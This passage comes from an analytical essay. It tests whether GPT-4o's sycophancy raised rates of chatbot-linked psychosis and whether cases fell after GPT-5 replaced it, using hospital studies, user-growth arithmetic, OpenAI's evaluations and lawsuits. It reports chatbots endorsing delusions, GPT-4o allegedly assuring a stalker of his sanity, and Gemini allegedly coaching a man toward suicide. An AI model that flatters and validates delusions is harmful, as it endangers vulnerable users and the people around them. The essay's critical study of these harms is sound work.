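| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI, but no record of chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The high share of first episodes fits the Human Line accounts, in which few people mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just beginning are "hungry for answers" about what they are experiencing. The share may also be high because doctors tend to take a fuller history from someone who has never been psychotic before, and so have more chance to hear about a chatbot. The AI psychosis patients were also younger than the others, and younger people may use chatbots more.

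A first episode does not mean that the chatbot caused the illness. The raters judged that it had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and set off new ones in only three. In six others, the chatbot was the subject of the delusion, and in the last, the patient had built up a harmful story with it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, similarly describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the main cause. For many of these patients, then, the illness and the delusional spiral began at different times, and a change to ChatGPT could worsen an illness that had begun months earlier.

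The 28 cases were about one in 7,700 of Vanderbilt's mental health patients. In Denmark, the 11 patients with delusions were about one in 4,900, although the search there stopped before the summer of 2025. If the spring updates had caused most such cases, the Danish rate should have been much lower than Vanderbilt's, but it was higher. This is only weak evidence against the updates having caused most cases, because the two teams defined and looked for cases differently, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

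### Does the release of GPT-4o explain the Vanderbilt cases?

Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 24 came to the hospital after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The preprint's summary links this to GPT-4o being "more sycophantic". Whether 24 is a lot depends on how many we should expect.

The study period lasted 1,232 days, and GPT-4o had been released for 703 of them, counting from 13 May 2024. At a constant rate, the expected number of cases after the release would be

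28 × (703 / 1,232) ≈ 16.

A bare majority of cases after the release would therefore not be evidence that the rate rose. But 24 is well above 16, and chance would produce a count at least that high only about once in 800 times, so the rate did rise.

But we shouldn't expect a constant rate, because ChatGPT grew from zero to about 900 million weekly users during the study. If we draw straight lines between OpenAI's published user figures, starting from zero at launch, and add up the weekly users, about 85% of the total comes after GPT-4o's release. User growth alone would then put about 24 of the 28 cases after the release, which is the number the Vanderbilt team found.

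The exact match is partly luck. The audience size for 2023 and early 2024 is a guess, but halving it only changes the expected number to 26, and raising it by half only changes it to 22. The figures also cover the whole world, and use in the United States probably grew more slowly than elsewhere in 2025, which would lower the expected number. The increase in messages per user would raise it. Under any of these assumptions, the split at May 2024 shows no sign that GPT-4o raised the risk per user.

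The split also mixes several models together. The cases after May 2024 include those from August 2025 onwards, when GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default. More than half of the expected cases fall in that last period because the audience was largest then. Some patients had probably never used ChatGPT. The search matched the word "ChatGPT" for only 15 of the 28 cases, so the team found at least nine of the 24 later cases without that match. If OpenAI's revisions made GPT-4o much more sycophantic in early 2025, as the complaints of that spring suggest, May 2024 is the wrong date at which to divide the cases.

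A count by date would be far more informative. With only 28 cases in forty months, monthly numbers would be too small to read, but half-years might work. If growth in use explained everything, about seven of the 28 cases should fall between April and September 2025. If the risk per user had also doubled in those six months, we would expect about 11, and if it had tripled, about 14. Growth alone would produce 14 or more less than once in 250 times, so the hospital's records could confirm or rule out a large effect, though a doubling could easily go undetected. It would be better to count cases by when symptoms began than by the date of the visit. Psychiatrists usually ask about onset and write it down, so the charts may already contain a rough date for many patients.

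Counting patients with neutral chatbot use could help show whether doctors were just paying more attention to chatbots. If publicity made staff ask about chatbots more often, the number of these patients should have risen too. A jump in AI psychosis without a matching jump in neutral use would suggest that chatbots had become more harmful. Counting patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use could help test the suggestion that AI has only replaced religion as a subject of delusions. If that explained the whole rise, this group should have grown as fast as the group with AI psychosis. Some of these patients may have used a chatbot without telling anyone, which would make the comparison less reliable. The Danish team could make a similar comparison with the 32 patients who seemed to benefit from chatbots.

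### What other clinicians have seen

Outside these two studies, the evidence is mostly clinicians' impressions, which conflict. John Torous, a Harvard-affiliated psychiatrist, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that what he and his colleagues were seeing in emergency departments and outpatient clinics "seems very different" from the press reports. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* cites a Vanderbilt psychologist who had seven patients in one year whose delusions grew after long conversations with AI. Some or all of these seven may be among the 28. It also cites a forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis, who in one year evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies and found that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two.

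Courts refer people for such evaluations because something has gone badly wrong, so two out of 30 is less surprising than it sounds. A hospital specialist can also have seven patients while most colleagues have none, so Torous and the Vanderbilt psychologist could both be describing their own clinics accurately. Neither account shows how the number of cases changed from one year to the next.

### Would a rise show up in psychosis totals?

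National statistics count everyone who becomes psychotic, whether or not anyone asked them about chatbots. A special report in Psychiatric News, which Fox News quotes, said there were as yet "no epidemiological studies or systematic population-level analyses" of the mental health effects of chatbots. Total admissions and first diagnoses for 2025 could fill part of that gap, but only if the effect was large.

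At the usual incidence of 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, the Central Denmark Region's 1.4 million residents would have about 370 new cases a year. In 19 years out of 20, chance alone would move that count by up to 38 in either direction, so chatbots would have to raise it by more than 10% before anyone could be fairly sure of the increase. The Danish team found 11 patients with delusions in almost three years, and some of them may already have been ill.

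Chance matters less in a larger country. The United States, with about 340 million people, would have around 90,000 new cases a year, and chance would change that number by less than 1%. But drug use, access to care and the way doctors assign diagnoses can also change the total. If these can shift it by 5% from one year to the next, they could hide about 4,500 extra cases.

Scott Alexander's strict estimate of one person in 100,000 a year would mean chatbots account for about 3,400 new cases a year in the United States, and a 5% shift could hide these too. So if psychiatric totals for 2025 were flat, that would rule out tens of thousands of new psychotic illnesses but not several thousand, and it could not show whether a smaller number had begun to rise in April.

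Admissions might reflect chatbots' effects more than first diagnoses do. If the Vanderbilt raters were right, the chatbot did not trigger the symptoms in about nine out of ten cases. Many of those patients would eventually have been diagnosed without it, so they would add little to the number of new illnesses. But a chatbot that worsens symptoms could put someone in hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, or bring the admission forward by some months.

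Finding out when the spirals began will probably require chat logs as well as hospital records. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes plans by psychiatrists in San Francisco and scientists at Stanford to compare patients' logs with their mental health history and treatment. The records would contain a doctor's diagnosis, which most cases in the press lack. To find out whether the risk rose in spring 2025, the researchers would also need logs from a clinic's other patients, including those whose doctors didn't mention chatbots in their notes.

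## Did the cases fall when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o?

Too few of the later cases have an onset date to show whether new cases fell after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI moved most ChatGPT users to GPT-5 within days of 7 August 2025, whether they wanted to switch or not. If GPT-4o caused the excess of delusional spirals, new cases should have fallen soon afterwards, except among people who kept using it. If growth in use caused the excess, new cases should have risen, and if the memory features caused it, the number should have stayed the same. OpenAI also changed several other things in the same months, so even a clear rise or fall would be hard to attribute to the switch.

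The size of the fall we should expect depends on who kept GPT-4o. Let *k* be how many times riskier GPT-4o is than GPT-5, *g* the growth in users, and *f* the share of new spirals that would have begun among people who went back to GPT-4o. The number of new cases after the switch, as a multiple of the number before, is then

*g* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *k*).

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the end of July and 800 million in October, so *g* is about 1.14. Suppose GPT-4o was three times as risky as GPT-5, since it reinforced delusions roughly three times as much in simulated conversations inside ChatGPT. If the people who went back to GPT-4o had accounted for 5% of spirals, new cases should have fallen by 58%. If they had accounted for half, new cases should have fallen by only 24%. Half is quite possible even though few users went back, because people who talked to GPT-4o for hours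 a day were more likely both to want it back and to be at risk. If GPT-4o was no riskier than GPT-5, cases should have risen by 14%.

### What else changed that autumn?

Paying users lost GPT-4o only briefly, while free users never got it back. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours. Nobody has published cases by plan, so we can't check whether they fell further among free users, as they should have if GPT-4o was causing them. The comparison could also be skewed because the subscribers who chose GPT-4o were not a random sample of subscribers.

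People who chose GPT-4o also did not always get it. According to OpenAI's release notes, from 3 October the company sent conversations that showed acute distress to the updated GPT-5 Instant, even if the user had selected another model that answers without a reasoning step, such as GPT-4o. This probably protected some GPT-4o users, and so made the two groups more alike. It may have done less for people in a delusional spiral, who are often elated and may not sound distressed.

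OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT just before GPT-5 came out. Futurism's *Losing Touch* reports that in early August the company admitted that ChatGPT sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and added a notice about time spent, similar to Netflix's. Futurism soon found that the chatbot still missed obvious signs of a crisis. But if cases did fall that month, the reminders may have contributed by prompting some people to stop chatting.

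GPT-5 also kept changing. In October OpenAI extended its written rules for its models to cover delusions and mania, with examples of how to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing a false belief. That same month, it was under commercial pressure to make ChatGPT friendlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Altman wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. OpenAI later said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

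A friendlier model is not necessarily more dangerous. GPT-5.2 Instant, for example, was one of the two safest models that Nicholls and colleagues tested. But comparing the months before and after August 2025 does not isolate the effect of replacing GPT-4o, because the later months included at least three versions of GPT-5, reminders, rerouted conversations and a public that had read about AI psychosis. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly* reports that, at launch, ChatGPT chose between versions of GPT-5 without telling users which one was answering, so a patient's own account of which model they used may not be reliable.

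### OpenAI's before-and-after figures

OpenAI has published four comparisons of how often its models respond badly to people with serious mental health symptoms. The earliest is in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), posted on 26 August. The other three are in its October post on sensitive conversations, and *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives exact scores for one of them.

| Versions compared | Conversations | Who judged the replies | Reduction in undesired replies |
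|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 at launch | Mental health emergencies | OpenAI does not say | More than 25% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 of 3 October | Difficult ones, with 677 replies in all | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 39% |
| GPT-5 of 15 August and of 3 October | Recent real conversations | OpenAI does not say | 65% |
| GPT-5 of 15 August and of 3 October | More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | AI models | 90% |

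These figures can't be put on a single scale. If GPT-4o gave 100 undesired replies, the first row implies that GPT-5 gave about 75 at launch, the third row implies that the October version gave 26, and the clinicians' comparison implies 61. This must be partly because real conversations are mostly easier than the ones the clinicians saw, so a model can improve a lot on real conversations and less on the clinicians' set. The clinicians' figure is the most useful for a comparison with GPT-4o, because we know who judged the replies and that the test was meant to be hard. However, the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, and random judgments would agree half the time.

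The 90% in the last row is the easiest figure to misread. In the AI-graded test, acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI had built the test around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, so the August version was bound to score badly. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to teach the new model and to track its performance. The result shows that the model learned what OpenAI set out to teach it, but not how it would respond to a kind of delusion that the guides don't cover.

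The low August score affects when we should expect cases to fall. At launch, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o but still often failed in the conversations most relevant here. OpenAI's August post gave the example of someone who tells ChatGPT they can drive around the clock because two nights without sleep have shown them they are invincible. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could subtly reinforce the idea, and said it was working on an update. If the number of cases depends on the quality of the replies, we should look for a modest fall in August and a larger one after 3 October.

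All four figures measure replies, not the number of people who became ill. A reply counts as undesired if it does not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines, which cover much more than endorsing a delusion. In the Stanford chat logs, 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. If the clinicians' 39% reduction applied to those messages, about 18% would still do so, and a person in a spiral may read thousands of replies. We can't tell from these figures whether that is too few to keep a delusion going or enough for someone who remembers the encouraging replies and skims the rest.

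Outside experts who tested GPT-5 mostly agreed that it was safer. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose team compared it with GPT-4o in October, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. But delusional spirals happen in long conversations, and she said GPT-5's one weakness was that it could not pick up harmful patterns over the course of one.

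### Do the counts show a fall?

Most of the spirals in the dated Human Line accounts began between April and September 2025, and few began later. This drop could appear even if cases didn't fall, because the survey ran from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026, which left recent cases little time to reach it. If a family were equally likely to come forward at any time in the year after a spiral began, the survey would include 49% of the spirals that began in mid-May but only 22% of those that began in mid-November. The last quarter of 2025 would then show fewer than half as many cases as the second quarter even if spirals were beginning at a constant rate.

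Quarterly counts could also mask a fall in August, because the third quarter of 2025 contains 37 days before the switch and 55 from the switch onwards. Comparing July with September would be better, since the accounts give the month of onset and families had almost as long to report September cases as July ones. But the 86 dated accounts are spread over more than a year, so each of those months may contain only a handful.

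The best hospital data have a similar problem. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the Vanderbilt study, still divides its 28 patients only at the release of GPT-4o, although the records continue for eight months after GPT-5 replaced it. Going by OpenAI's published user figures, growth alone would put about 13 of the 28 after 7 August 2025. If GPT-5 had also halved the risk per user, we would expect about eight. The full dates would be useful but might still leave us unsure, because eight or fewer would turn up by chance about one time in 20 with no change in risk.

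Doctors' impressions don't settle whether cases fell after the switch either. Schechner and Jargon (2025), in *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*, a Wall Street Journal article from late December, report that leading psychiatrists had seen or reviewed dozens of such patients in nine months. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, had treated 12 in hospital and three more as outpatients. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in the middle of those nine months, which ran from spring to winter, but none of the doctors quoted describes a slowdown or an acceleration. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that in January 2026, more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told The New York Times about problems that chatbots had created or worsened. That figure gives little indication of when their patients fell ill.

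Schechner and Jargon also mention that Sakata and other doctors had begun to ask new patients about their AI use. These questions could hide a fall in cases, and could also exaggerate the earlier rise.

The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by The Observer, comes closest to saying that cases slowed. It reports that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT, "the most extreme effects appeared to ease, though they didn't disappear entirely". This may well be right, but the article gives no numbers to support it and doesn't specify which update it means. It also puts the Human Line Project's total at 376 in mid-April 2026, so reports were still arriving at the earlier rate of about one a day, regardless of when the cases began.

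### Cases after August 2025

The clearest published case of delusions with GPT-5 is a relapse. Ms A, a medical professional, had believed that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. Pierre and colleagues report that after she recovered in hospital from this first episode, which involved GPT-4o, her psychiatrist stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which was now running GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, when she had slept little because of air travel, the belief about her brother returned. She also thought that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital, compared with seven the first time.

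So a person can become delusional again while using a model that resists her more. Her case is weaker evidence about whether GPT-5 would have started the delusion, because she already had the idea, had lost sleep and had changed medication. A patient in London, whose drug-induced mania GPT-4o had encouraged, had a similar impression of the newer models. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, he writes that some seem "less human and a bit more robotic", and hopes this will protect people like him.

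One man's delusions appear to have lasted well beyond the switch. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe says that GPT-4o reinforced the delusions of her former boyfriend, who then stalked her. Her *Complaint* (2026) alleges that when people close to him urged him to see a mental health professional, he asked GPT-4o, and it told him he was a "level 10 in sanity". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*, OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 after an automated safety flag and restored it after a human review. Doe says she sent the company a formal abuse notice in November, and police arrested him in January. If he was still using GPT-4o that autumn, his case fits the prediction that delusions would persist among people who kept using it. But his delusions began before the switch, so he is not a new case, and by then they may have continued without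 any chatbot's encouragement.

A lawsuit by a plaintiff named Hebert offers some evidence that cases did fall. Tech Observer reports that it alleges psychological harm from March to August 2025, which would mean the harm ended in the month GPT-5 arrived. But a single case proves little, and unlike most of the related suits, this one isn't mainly about psychosis.

Chat logs would allow a better comparison. Someone who was in the middle of a delusional spiral on 7 August and carried on with the new model serves as their own control, because the model changed while the person, the belief and the memory settings stayed the same. If the chatbot endorsed the delusion less that week and the user's conviction weakened over the next few weeks, that would be good evidence that the old model had been sustaining it. The Stanford logs contain too little GPT-5 data for this.

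Hebert filed suit on 6 May 2026, 14 months after the alleged harm began, and Allan Brooks filed after six months. With similar delays, a spiral that began in October 2025 would reach the courts between April and December 2026, so the first suits over GPT-5 should be appearing by now. But the 2026 suits described here still concern GPT-4o. The OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026) describes another of these, filed by Darian DeCruise, a college student in Georgia who says the model convinced him that he was a prophet.

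Lawsuits may undercount GPT-5 cases, because lawyers have a reason to prefer clients who used GPT-4o. OpenAI publicly withdrew a version of GPT-4o for sycophancy and has made no comparable admission about GPT-5. Families and doctors don't choose cases this way, so their reports would be a better guide, although these can be slow too. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in Britain whose conversations with a chatbot began three months before her parents took her to hospital with delusions and total insomnia. Her parents learned of the conversations only after confiscating her phone.

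Cases involving only other companies' chatbots, such as Grok or Gemini, could serve as a control group, because OpenAI's change of model can't have affected them. If those cases had stayed level after August 2025 while ChatGPT's fell, the change of model would be the likely reason. A fall in both would suggest that the press had lost interest or that the public had become warier. There are too few dated cases to make this comparison. The Observer identified at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases of death or serious psychiatric harm. Fourteen of the suits are continuing, and it links 12 of those to GPT-4o. Another is against Google, whose Gemini allegedly drew Jonathan Gavalas into a delusional world and coached him through suicide. His father sued in February 2026, but the Observer doesn't report when the delusions began.

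In April 2025, at the height of the trouble with GPT-4o, doctors detained Jim, the British man who became psychotic while talking to Grok. His case shows that severe cases were occurring that spring independently of OpenAI's updates, so some would probably have continued after OpenAI replaced the model.

### Grief for GPT-4o

Many people were unhappy after the switch because they missed GPT-4o. Some told OpenAI that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Users protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune), and some held a funeral, according to The Observer.

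This distress is not evidence of delusion. A person can be fond of a chatbot, know that it is software, and still be upset when a company takes it away. Some users had practical complaints. OpenAI says that subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to another model. OpenAI measures attachment separately from psychosis and mania. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, about twice the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and noted that the categories overlap. Counting all the distress that followed August 2025 as AI psychosis would therefore show an increase in cases when they may have fallen.

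Grief and delusion overlapped in people who believed that GPT-4o was conscious, because that false belief led them to mourn its retirement as a death. They also had the strongest motive to keep using it, so the final retirement, which left nobody on the old model, might look like a second chance to test whether cases fell without it.

Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still choosing GPT-4o on a given day. Even if each of them had been 100 times as likely as other users to begin a spiral, they would have accounted for about 9% of new cases, and a fall of that size would be too small to detect in any of the counts described here. Some of them may also have moved their companion to another company's chatbot. Anyone who did so in February 2026 would have dropped out of ChatGPT's figures without getting better.
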